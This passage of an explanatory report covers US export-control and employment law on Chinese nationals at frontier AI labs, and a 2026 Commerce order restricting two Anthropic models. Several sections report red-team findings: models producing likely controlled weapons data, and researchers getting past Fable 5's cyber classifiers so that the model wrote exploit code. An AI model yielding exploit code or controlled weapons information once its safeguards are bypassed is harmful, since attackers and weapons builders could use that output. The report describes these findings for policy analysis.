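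The company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to that country. It might therefore need a licence to explain something to Lin, the imagined Chinese citizen on a work visa, but not to a French colleague in the same meeting. Some exceptions let companies release certain technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

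Each application covers one person. The employer submits the person's passport, visa and work permit, describes exactly what it wants to release and where, and attaches a résumé covering education, jobs, research and military service. The employer must explain any gaps. Commerce uses the résumé to judge whether the technology might reach somebody who shouldn't have it. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its policy is to approve an application if that risk is acceptable and the employer agrees to the licence's conditions. These normally include a yearly report on the person's visa and job, and the person's written promise not to pass the technology on without permission.

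So nationality determines whether Lin needs a licence, but Lin's own history can affect whether Commerce grants one. Lin can do other work while the application is pending. If Lin then gets a green card, the licence and the yearly reports are no longer needed. If the rule is meant to stop theft, this is a weakness, because someone with a green card can still have relatives or business interests in China. Linwei Ding, for example, got his green card the year before he began copying Google's files.

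### The stricter rules for arms

The State Department controls military technology under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover "technical data", meaning information needed to design, make or operate weapons and other defence articles. The Commerce Department separately controls civil and dual-use technology under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

Lin has a reasonable chance of getting a Commerce licence but almost no chance of getting one under the arms rules, which have a policy of denial for Chinese nationals, according to Just Security. Gao, the Canadian citizen born in Shanghai, might fall under the same policy because the arms rules also count past citizenships.

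AI labs test whether their models can help people build weapons, and a successful test could produce technical data. According to Just Security, labs may therefore have to keep Chinese nationals out of certain weapons-related tests, while still letting them use the models for other work.

### The rule on model weights

Export law first covered the weights of some AI models in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations to the control list. A company would need a licence to send such weights anywhere abroad. The Commerce Department would presume against approval, except for 18 US partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan.

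The rule did not apply to models whose weights the developer had published, or to closed models less capable than the best published one, since a rival could download something better. Commerce was strict about the rest because weights are easy to copy and because it considered the potential harm from even one diversion extreme.

The rule was the strictest general control the US government has written for model weights, but it did not require a licence for deemed exports to employees of companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partners, whatever the employees' nationality. The National Law Review describes the exemption as covering "permanent regular employees", so a short-term contractor might not have qualified. Under this rule, an American lab could have given Lin access to its weights without a licence, though sending a copy to Shanghai would still have been an ordinary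 export.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The administration stopped enforcing the rule but did not legally rescind it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still in effect a year later because Commerce had not completed the formal steps to repeal it.

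Commerce's new rule on advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. It removed the entry for model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). No general control on model weights has replaced it, although Commerce can still impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

### When a model writes the controlled information

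Removing the weights from the list left open how the law treats controlled information that a model produces. Export law defines technology by its content, regardless of whether an engineer or a machine wrote it. If a model gives Lin a usable design for a controlled part, the lab may have exported that design to China, even though the design was never in the lab's files.

Current models can probably produce information that the arms rules cover. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute and an expert who had helped the State Department decide which items those rules cover. They asked models from four American developers straightforward questions, without trying to bypass the safeguards. Every model produced information that the rules would probably cover, in at least one category of weapon or equipment. The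 testers did not build anything to check whether the information was accurate, and they kept the categories secret for safety, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work.

The exemption for published information may not cover a model's answers, even if the model learned only from public material. A model can combine facts from many public sources into a design that nobody has published, and an answer to one user isn't a publication, because only that user sees it. The State Department's arms rules also exempt only certain forms of publication, such as material in libraries or bookshops, so some information on a public website may be exempt under Commerce's rules but not under the State Department's.

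Export officials designed these rules for identifiable transfers between known parties, but people can use a model at any time from anywhere, as Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out. A specialist can spend hours working out whether blueprints need a licence before a manufacturer sends them abroad. A model produces new text in seconds, and nobody can classify that text until it exists, by which time an employee has read it.

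The lab may still be liable. Just Security argues that the company that developed the model and gave the user access is the most likely exporter, although neither Commerce nor the State Department has issued authoritative guidance on this. Civil penalties for export violations don't depend on intent, so a company can't avoid them just by showing that a user tricked the model.

A lab can manage this problem more easily with its employees than with the public, because it knows which employee is typing and can find out their status, whereas a customer can hide both. It can also identify the riskiest jobs. An engineer who uses a model to fix payroll software is unlikely to receive missile data, but someone who tests the model's knowledge of missiles is trying to get it. However, internal models may be more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards.

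### Control plans and graded vetting

Defence contractors, chip companies and universities have long managed such risks with technology control plans, which are written rules on who may access controlled technology and under what safeguards. BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training, and a way for the company to check its own compliance. An employer must include its plan when it applies for a deemed-export licence.

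As part of such a plan, Just Security proposes matching vetting to access, much as the SL5 Standard does. For the few people who could move raw weights, it suggests adapting the government's security clearance guidelines. These employees would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the checks would continue after they started work.

The proposal's main advantage is that it doesn't treat a job title or passport as a measure of danger. A Chinese accountant with no access to the models would face less scrutiny than a Canadian engineer who guards the weights. The lab would also need licences for only a few jobs. Labs could begin without waiting for Congress, because regulators already know control plans from other industries.

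The weakness is that export law does not cover green-card holders, so a lab that used its control plan only to vet foreign persons would have vetted neither Ding nor Alfozan. To include them, the lab would have to vet everyone with the same access, including citizens. That would also be legally safer, because a lab that checked green-card holders but not citizens would invite discrimination claims.

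Under the proposal, Chinese nationals would still be judged by nationality. They would need licences in cases where a French or Japanese colleague could use an exception, and would still face the policy of denial for arms data. The proposal also doesn't specify how many contacts in China are too many. Nearly everyone who grew up there has friends and relatives there, so a strict standard could work much like a ban, while a loose one might exclude nobody. A lab needs to decide what would lead it to refuse access, and to give employees a way to contest a refusal.

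### California's law on background reports

A lab that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant in California has to follow the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. The lab must tell the applicant in writing what the investigation will cover, get written permission, and let the applicant ask for a copy of the report.

That last right can complicate counterintelligence. If the report says an applicant has met a suspected intelligence officer, giving the applicant a copy could reveal how much the investigators know. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the law can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, according to Just Security.

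The same right protects innocent people. Many Chinese people share a few surnames, and different Chinese names can have the same English spelling. An investigator might easily confuse an applicant with someone who works for a military university, and the applicant can correct the mistake only if they learn about it.

Just Security suggests that Congress override the relevant parts of such state laws for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave the protections in place for everyone else. A lab could also do more of the work with its own staff, because the duties described here apply to reports from outside firms. It would then need investigators who could read Chinese records and understand Chinese institutions.

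### Whom employment law protects

The main federal law on citizenship and hiring is the section of the Immigration and Nationality Act that appears in the U.S. Code as *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*. It forbids employers with more than three employees from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire or fire people. It protects US citizens and nationals, green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum from this kind of discrimination, but not people on work visas, so Zhao, the green-card holder, is protected and Lin isn't.

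Zhao could lose that protection by waiting too long to apply for US citizenship. Permanent residents are no longer covered if they don't apply within six months of becoming eligible, which is usually after five years. This particularly affects Chinese citizens, many of whom would have to give up their Chinese citizenship because China doesn't recognise dual nationality. Zhao might keep Chinese citizenship to make it easier to look after elderly parents in China.

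An employer may still discriminate by citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. If a defence contract allows only US citizens to do certain work, the lab can turn Zhao down for that work. An employer may also prefer a citizen to an equally qualified non-citizen, but this doesn't justify rejecting Zhao in favour of a weaker candidate.

The fines are small for a company that pays researchers millions of dollars. The statute sets them at $250 to $2,000 per person for a first order and up to $10,000 for repeated violations, before adjustments for inflation. A judge can also order the employer to hire the victims and give them back pay. The US government can also pursue employers for favouring foreigners. It accused Facebook of reserving some jobs for visa holders, and the company settled for $14 million. Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of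 Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch* uses the case to show the risks of ignoring this law.

National origin discrimination means treating people worse because of where they or their ancestors came from. Claims against an employer the size of a frontier lab come under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which protects people on visas as well as citizens. It would protect Chen, the naturalised American, from a manager who distrusted anyone born in China.

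The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that Title VII doesn't forbid discrimination by citizenship as such, but that an employer may not use a citizenship rule as a cover for discrimination by national origin. If a lab hired visa holders from Canada and France but rejected all those from China, a court might well ask whether citizenship was the real reason.

Title VII also has a national-security exception. An employer may reject someone who hasn't met a security requirement that the government has imposed under a statute or executive order, such as holding a security clearance. A lab's own security policy or a voluntary industry standard doesn't qualify. It is less clear whether the exception would cover a lab that rejected someone on an intelligence agency's advice under one of the voluntary partnerships the White House ordered in June 2026.

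Other laws may give Lin more protection than the Immigration and Nationality Act does. Section 1981, a civil-rights law from the 1860s, gives everyone the same right to make contracts, and some federal courts have let non-citizens use it to sue private employers. California's employment regulations also restrict discrimination by immigration status. A California lab should therefore not assume it can freely reject people on visas.

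### How General Motors went too far

In April 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a case that shows how a company can break employment law while trying to obey export law. GM had a legitimate reason to ask about its workers' status because it needed to know who could see controlled technology without a licence.

But the company also required green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work, until at least September 2021, according to the Justice Department. The company didn't need to see the passport, because a permanent resident of the United States can see the technology whatever their other citizenship. Applicants could still lose a job if their passport had expired and their home government was slow or unwilling to renew it.

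General Motors had also merged its export check with the check that every US employer makes of a new worker's right to work. Workers may choose which documents to show for the right-to-work check from an official list, but General Motors made new employees who weren't citizens produce specific documents that the law didn't require. In the settlement, the company agreed to separate the checks, stop demanding the passports, train its staff and accept monitoring.

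The current version of the Justice Department's advice for other employers, *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), points out that neither set of export rules contains hiring requirements. Employers therefore can't cite those rules to restrict a job to US citizens. The department recommends checking export status only for jobs that involve controlled technology, telling workers why the employer is asking, and storing the documents separately.

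A frontier lab could easily repeat the carmaker's mistake. Its security team might want to know about every employee's foreign passports because foreign governments can pressure employees. The lab would take less legal risk by asking everyone with the same access the same questions about foreign ties, as part of security vetting, than by demanding extra documents from green-card holders in the name of export law.

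### Lin and Zhao apply for the same job

Suppose a private lab in California wants to hire an engineer to maintain the servers that hold its model weights. The job involves no government contract and requires no security clearance. Two qualified candidates, Lin and Zhao, apply.

The lab can't advertise the job as open only to US citizens. It can ask all applicants whether they have the right to work in the United States and whether they will need visa sponsorship, as the Justice Department (2019) advises. Lin will need sponsorship, but Zhao won't. An employer can generally decline to sponsor visas, and a lab that sponsored no one would have a simple, lawful reason to turn Lin down.

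If the lab does want Lin, it has to work out what the job would reveal to Lin. The weights are no longer on the control list, so the lab would not need a licence just because Lin could access them, unless Commerce had issued a special order. But the servers might also hold controlled source code or technical information about the hardware. If exporting that material to China would need a licence, the lab must get one before Lin sees it. It could hire Lin immediately for the rest of the work, or assign the controlled part to someone else.

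Zhao needs no licence for any of this. The lab can vet Zhao the same way as everyone else who would have this access, and it can reject Zhao if it finds a real problem, such as a secret stake in a competing company. Having parents in Chengdu is a weaker reason. If the lab rejected Zhao for that alone but hired someone with parents in Moscow or Tel Aviv, Zhao could argue that the real reason was national origin.

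| | Lin (work visa) | Zhao (green card) |
|---|---|---|
| The lab must | Get any licence needed for China before releasing controlled technology | Treat Zhao like a citizen under export law |
| The lab may | Decline to sponsor a visa; hire Lin with limited access; apply the vetting it uses for everyone in the role | Apply the same vetting; prefer an equally qualified citizen |
| The lab may not | Reject Lin for being born in China or ethnically Chinese | Reject Zhao for that reason or for not being a citizen; demand a Chinese passport for the export check |
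| Legally risky | Rejecting Chinese visa holders while hiring those from other countries | Rejecting Zhao only because of relatives in China |

The lab could therefore lawfully end up with neither, one or both of them, but it couldn't lawfully adopt a rule barring Chinese citizens from the job. Such a rule would exclude Zhao because of citizenship, which no statute, regulation or contract in this example requires.

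### The United Kingdom

American export law still applies to American technology at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. Releasing that technology there to a Chinese citizen can count as a "deemed reexport" to China and require a US licence, although the Bureau of Industry and Security says some releases to foreign employees abroad are exempt. Under the bureau's test, a Chinese citizen with permanent residence in Britain would normally count as British. Britain's export law has no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule, but its discrimination law is stricter about nationality than America's. The Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race, so a London lab that rejected Lin for being a Chinese citizen would be discriminating by race, whatever visa Lin held. The act allows discrimination to safeguard national security if it is proportionate. A lab that relied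 on this exception would probably have to explain why it couldn't instead have hired Lin and limited Lin's access.

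## What happened when the US barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied the deemed-export rule, which the department normally uses for things like chip designs and source code, to a commercial service with hundreds of millions of users. It lasted eighteen days. Because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, it is the closest the United States has come to a nationality rule inside a frontier lab.

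### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that appeared to seek help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, who were to use it for defence.

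At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter's main demand. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply.

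This wording covers places as well as people. If using a model counts as receiving an export, an American citizen working in Paris would also have needed a licence. But "foreign person" in export law doesn't include green-card holders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and many news reports described the order as a ban on "any foreign national". If the letter used "foreign person" in its usual legal sense, though, Zhao, the imagined green-card holder in California, could have kept using both models, while Lin, who has a work visa, could not.

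Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to act, according to NDTV, which drew on reporting by *The New York Times*. The company could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. Virginia Business' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026) reported that, on the same day, more than 50 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to lift the restrictions, which they said hampered efforts to stop cyberattacks. Over 150 experts eventually signed an open letter making the request.

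Lutnick partly relaxed the restrictions in a second letter on 26 June. The letter exempted the organisations on an attached list, "their foreign national employees" and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies, government agencies and other institutions. Lutnick called them "trusted partners" and kept the right to change the list at any time.

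For Mythos 5, the second letter made a person's employer matter more than their citizenship. The quoted exemption doesn't distinguish between countries, so a Chinese engineer at a listed company could use the model, but a British engineer at an unlisted one could not. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for the next four days Anthropic's foreign employees could legally use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, the version designed for the public.

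The table shows when the letters required a licence for a person in the United States. Whether that person could use the models also depended on Anthropic, which had switched them off and had always limited Mythos 5 to selected partners.

| Person | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, working for Anthropic | Both models | Fable 5 only | Neither |
| Lin, working for a listed organisation | Both models | Fable 5 only | Neither |
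| Lin, working anywhere else | Both models | Both models | Neither |
| Zhao, working anywhere | Neither, on the usual definition | Neither | Neither |

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day. Only the American organisations approved on 26 June regained access to Mythos 5. Although the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, could have the model back.

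Anthropic made some concessions. It trained a new classifier to block the behaviour that had alarmed officials, and accepted that this would also block more harmless programming requests. It also made four commitments:

- It would give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- It would quickly tell officials about serious ways of getting past its safeguards.
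- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It would help develop a voluntary security and testing standard for all frontier labs.

Anthropic presents these partly as a continuation of existing work, so it is unclear which ones the department insisted on. None of them mentions the nationality of Anthropic's staff. If officials had mainly feared the company's foreign engineers, they would probably have asked for stricter vetting or limits on access, though they could have done so privately.

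### Why lawyers called the order new

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in an article on Mondaq. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department notify a particular company that it needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call such a notice an "is-informed" letter, and it can take effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation.

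Mayer Brown thinks this was the first time the department had treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. The Biden administration's 2025 rule had covered model weights, not models. The letter didn't identify a product that the models would help someone develop, produce or use, although the legal definition of "technology" depends on one.

The department also treated remote access as an export. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that models like these normally run on servers in the United States. A customer abroad sends a question and receives an answer, but never receives the weights. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had said that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. These opinions were still on its website in June 2026.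 Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters thought the bureau lacked that power.

Under the older view, Lin can use a model at work without a licence unless the model produces controlled information, such as a design for a missile part. Under the view in the letter, a lab may need a licence before Lin can ask the model anything. Since each application covers one person, a lab with several hundred foreign engineers would need several hundred licences.

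Mayer Brown found no precedent for the order's worldwide scope either. The regulation concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, called this a considerable leap and thought officials had to go that far to get the models taken down, according to 董's article *Fable5下架”引发AI监管“武器化”猜测* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

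A Chinese agency could use an account registered in Canada, which gives a worldwide rule some logic, but it could also use one registered in Ohio. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic had described in February relied on thousands of fraudulent accounts, and people who create such accounts can also lie about their nationality.

A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's legal powers. The department lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, which may have left the court with nothing to block. It therefore remains unclear whether the order was legal and whether the department has the power to issue another.

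### What worried the government?

Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no evidence that this had happened, and Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details of the security concern.

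The apparent trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the government.

Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that less capable models could find them too. It later tested several models on the one flaw for which Fable 5 had written code, and all of them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration. If those tests are right, barring Chinese nationals from Fable 5 did not deny them the abilities described in Amazon's report.

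However, those tests don't show that Fable 5 was harmless, because another technique might have unlocked more. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" way past such safeguards that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, a technique like that could give the public much of what Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners.

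In Tech Policy Press, Joseph Hoefer distinguishes two ways to decide when to restrict a model. The government could ask whether the model gives adversaries something they can't get elsewhere, which is the test behind Anthropic's defence. Or it could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, on the grounds that nobody can take the ability back once it has spread. Hoefer takes both arguments seriously but notes that the second test could cover nearly every frontier model. The department never published which test it used.

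The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the administration had told Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company may well refuse to withdraw a product over a problem it thinks is trivial.

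Concern about China may have played a more direct part. Hoefer mentions a report that officials acted partly because a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and they feared it might distil the model. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. Semafor reported a different concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecoms company.

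Even if both reports are true, they concern outsiders who could use the model, as does the worry about Fable 5's safeguards, and not theft by an employee. Anthropic could have cut off an untrustworthy partner or repaired a gap in the safeguards. Barring foreign nationals does little about such a gap, because an American criminal can exploit it just as easily.

### The idea of barring foreign employees

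Some officials had already suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from using frontier models, early in the discussions that led to Trump's executive order on AI of 2 June. Just Security, citing the technology publication The Information, reports that industry resistance kept the idea out of the order. It is unclear from these accounts whether the ban would have covered every nationality or only some.

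In March, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, had told a court that Anthropic employed many foreign nationals. He argued that this increased the risk from adversaries where those employees had to obey their home country's national intelligence law. He was writing as Anthropic's opponent in a lawsuit, after the company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

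The June letter revived these worries across the industry. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had "strongly" made the case to the government for hiring from around the world. 董 adds that OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, warned employees not to coordinate a response with Anthropic or other labs, citing antitrust rules. Although the labs all wanted to keep their foreign staff, they couldn't easily argue for it together.

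It is hard to say how much the order disrupted Anthropic's research. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* says that many Anthropic employees are foreign nationals, but the company doesn't publish a figure. The government approved H-1B visas, a common type for skilled workers, for 219 Anthropic employees between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That number is an imperfect guide, because foreign staff can have other visas and some of the 219 may have since left or obtained green cards.

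The available accounts describe confusion more than lost work. Anthropic's managers changed their explanation several times, telling some staff that foreign companies might gain access to the models and others that someone had found a serious security flaw. NDTV reported that one employee asked colleagues, "Does anyone know what to believe?"

Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would drive many Chinese-born researchers at American labs back to China, Fortune (2026) reported the next day. Few people could have arranged an international move before the order ended, so it didn't test his prediction. It was also too short to show how much a lab's research would suffer if foreign staff lost access for a year.

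### Why Anthropic couldn't sort its users

The order failed as a nationality rule because Anthropic couldn't apply it to customers. An account might show an email address, a payment card and a rough location, but none of these establishes citizenship, so a Canadian living in Seattle looks much like an American neighbour. Citizenship is even harder to check for business customers, because a company may share access among its employees or build the model into a product with its own users.

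Law firms soon advised those companies to prepare. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig told them to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of people using AI. Such controls would be awkward for a cybersecurity firm with engineers from ten countries. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that a blunt restriction could "slow patching, fracture teams" and push people towards less visible workarounds.

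A lab can sort its employees by nationality much more easily than its customers, because it already checks employees' right to work. Anthropic could probably have identified most of its foreign employees within days, even if not within 90 minutes. So the shutdown is good evidence that a lab can't suddenly apply a nationality rule to the public, but weak evidence that it couldn't apply one to its staff. With months to prepare, a lab might check customers' passports, as some banks do, though many customers would go elsewhere and determined impostors would still get through.

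The order also made no exception for allies, whereas Belfield's proposed consortium would include Britain and Japan. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release. Under the letter, the institute's British staff would have needed an American licence to continue that work.

Brookings argues that the order damaged the administration's own plan to spread American AI around the world by encouraging governments that already wanted "AI sovereignty", or control over the AI their countries use. European officials and others complained about depending on decisions in Washington. A narrower order against Chinese and Russian nationals would have offended fewer allies, but Anthropic would still have had to identify them.

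### What replaced the order

The government's next steps focused on organisations instead of individuals' nationality. In late June it asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of trusted partners before the public. OpenAI planned to start with 20, according to NDTV's *Trump Tightens Grip On AI, Asks OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Release*. Because the request came before the release, OpenAI didn't have to take a model away from existing users or check their passports.

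Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both labs. Like Project Glasswing, such lists are easy to enforce, but they let officials, rather than the lab, favour one company over its competitors. The 26 June exemption had the same weakness, because a company left off the list could not use Mythos 5 even if a listed competitor could.

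The 2 June executive order had called for a voluntary framework within 60 days, under which labs would let the government examine powerful models before release. Hoefer described the resulting plan as "a pre-release cooperation mechanism" in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Possible limits on Americans' use of Chinese models were part of a separate negotiation.

Export controls returned to their more usual target, China's access to computing power. In August The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that the administration was working on a rule covering remote access to chips. In November the Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to advanced chips. These measures do not address which employees of an American lab may use its models.

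Anthropic still sees its foreign staff as a political vulnerability. In an October filing for its planned stock-market listing, it warned investors that its positions on AI policy might provoke "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" (Rahman, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*). Companies list many risks in such filings that never materialise. But the government could use visa decisions to remove foreign researchers from a lab without issuing any order about its models or arguing that using a model is an export.

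## What do restrictions cost in talent, and how does China hold on to its own?

A lab that turns away Chinese researchers loses their work, and China may gain it. How much the lab loses depends on how many it would otherwise employ. Most estimates are based on who writes research papers, but they differ in what they count.

### How much do US labs depend on Chinese researchers?

The claim that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign comes from *Voices of Innovation*, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET listed the 100 most published AI researchers at US institutions between 2010 and 2021, the 100 most cited, and the 100 with the highest h-index, a measure that combines publications and citations. After removing duplicates, this left 217 people.

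The 70 percent were "foreign-born or foreign-educated", a much broader category than foreign citizens. An American with a master's degree from Oxford could count. Fifty of the 217, or 23 percent, came from China. Most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired, and about three-quarters had worked at universities while publishing, so the study describes the people who built the field better than the staff of a frontier lab today.

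MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had a first degree from a Chinese university. This is the figure most often quoted about China, and it is based on a sample of authors at the NeurIPS conference. The share was 27 percent in 2019, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*, and by 2022 it had slightly passed the share with American first degrees, which was 37 percent.

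Just Security cites figures that 38 percent of all conference authors were educated in China and that 72 percent of China-educated researchers work in the United States. These figures are probably wrong. They match a web page labeled version 3.0 of MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, but MacroPolo has closed, and a notice on an archived staff profile, MacroPolo's *Yuxi Yuan*, says the site will publish nothing new. The genuine tracker had already put the Chinese-educated share of all authors at 47 percent in 2022.

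The Economist later applied MacroPolo's method to about 4,000 authors at NeurIPS 2025. Of those at American institutions, roughly 35 percent had a first degree from China, about the same share as had one from the United States. Of all the authors with a first degree from China, 68 percent had stayed there.

Frontier labs publish less and less, so conference papers are a poor guide to who works at them. The Economist also looked up 483 people whom OpenAI credited for its GPT-5 model and found that 15 percent had at least one Chinese degree. The list included marketing, design and leadership staff, so the share among researchers was probably higher. On a leaked list of researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab", half were described as being from China.

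| Study | People counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | 217 leading researchers at US institutions, 2010–2021 | 70% foreign-born or foreign-educated; 23% from China |
| MacroPolo | Authors at US institutions, NeurIPS 2022 | 38% with a Chinese first degree |
| The Economist | Authors at US institutions, NeurIPS 2025 | About 35% with a Chinese first degree |
| The Economist | 483 contributors to GPT-5 | 15% with any Chinese degree |

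These studies show that US labs would lose a lot of talent if people educated in China stopped coming. They don't show how many current employees a ban on Chinese citizens would remove, because none of them records citizenship.

### Who stays, and who never comes

Most of the Chinese researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) follows up on MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 authors, 100 of whom had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

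The ten who went to China were unusually influential. Two founded start-ups, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot's Kimi models are now among the best that anyone can download, and Anthropic has accused the company of distilling Claude.

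A sample drawn in 2019 can't include people who decided not to come, and their number seems to have grown. By The Economist's count, the share of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors who stayed in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 58 percent in 2022, and then to 68 percent. Among Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025.

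American restrictions only partly explain how China keeps its AI talent. In 2025, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties to China. Chinese universities and companies have also improved a great deal. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance said frontier work was now possible in China. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree, so China can build strong models without people trained in America.

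### What suspicion did to careers

No study has followed researchers whom a frontier lab excluded for their nationality. The closest evidence comes from universities after 2016, when US–China relations worsened and scientists with links to China faced visa delays, grant investigations and prosecution under the China Initiative.

Yu Xie and four colleagues used affiliations on published papers to trace scientists with Chinese surnames who began their careers in the United States and later moved abroad. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, with a 75 percent increase after the China Initiative began in 2018. Two-thirds of those who left in 2021 went to mainland China or Hong Kong, up from about half in 2010. Departures had already been growing for years before the initiative,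 and China was spending more on science, so the initiative can't account for the whole increase.

Xie's team also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. Sixty-one percent had considered leaving the country, and 45 percent of those with federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more, but 89 percent said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Scientists who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, and far fewer people leave than consider leaving.

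Other researchers have used a stronger design, difference-in-differences. It measures how much one group changed after an event and subtracts the change in a similar group that the event should have affected less. This removes the effect of trends common to both groups, such as a general fall in funding.

Three studies of this kind found losses:

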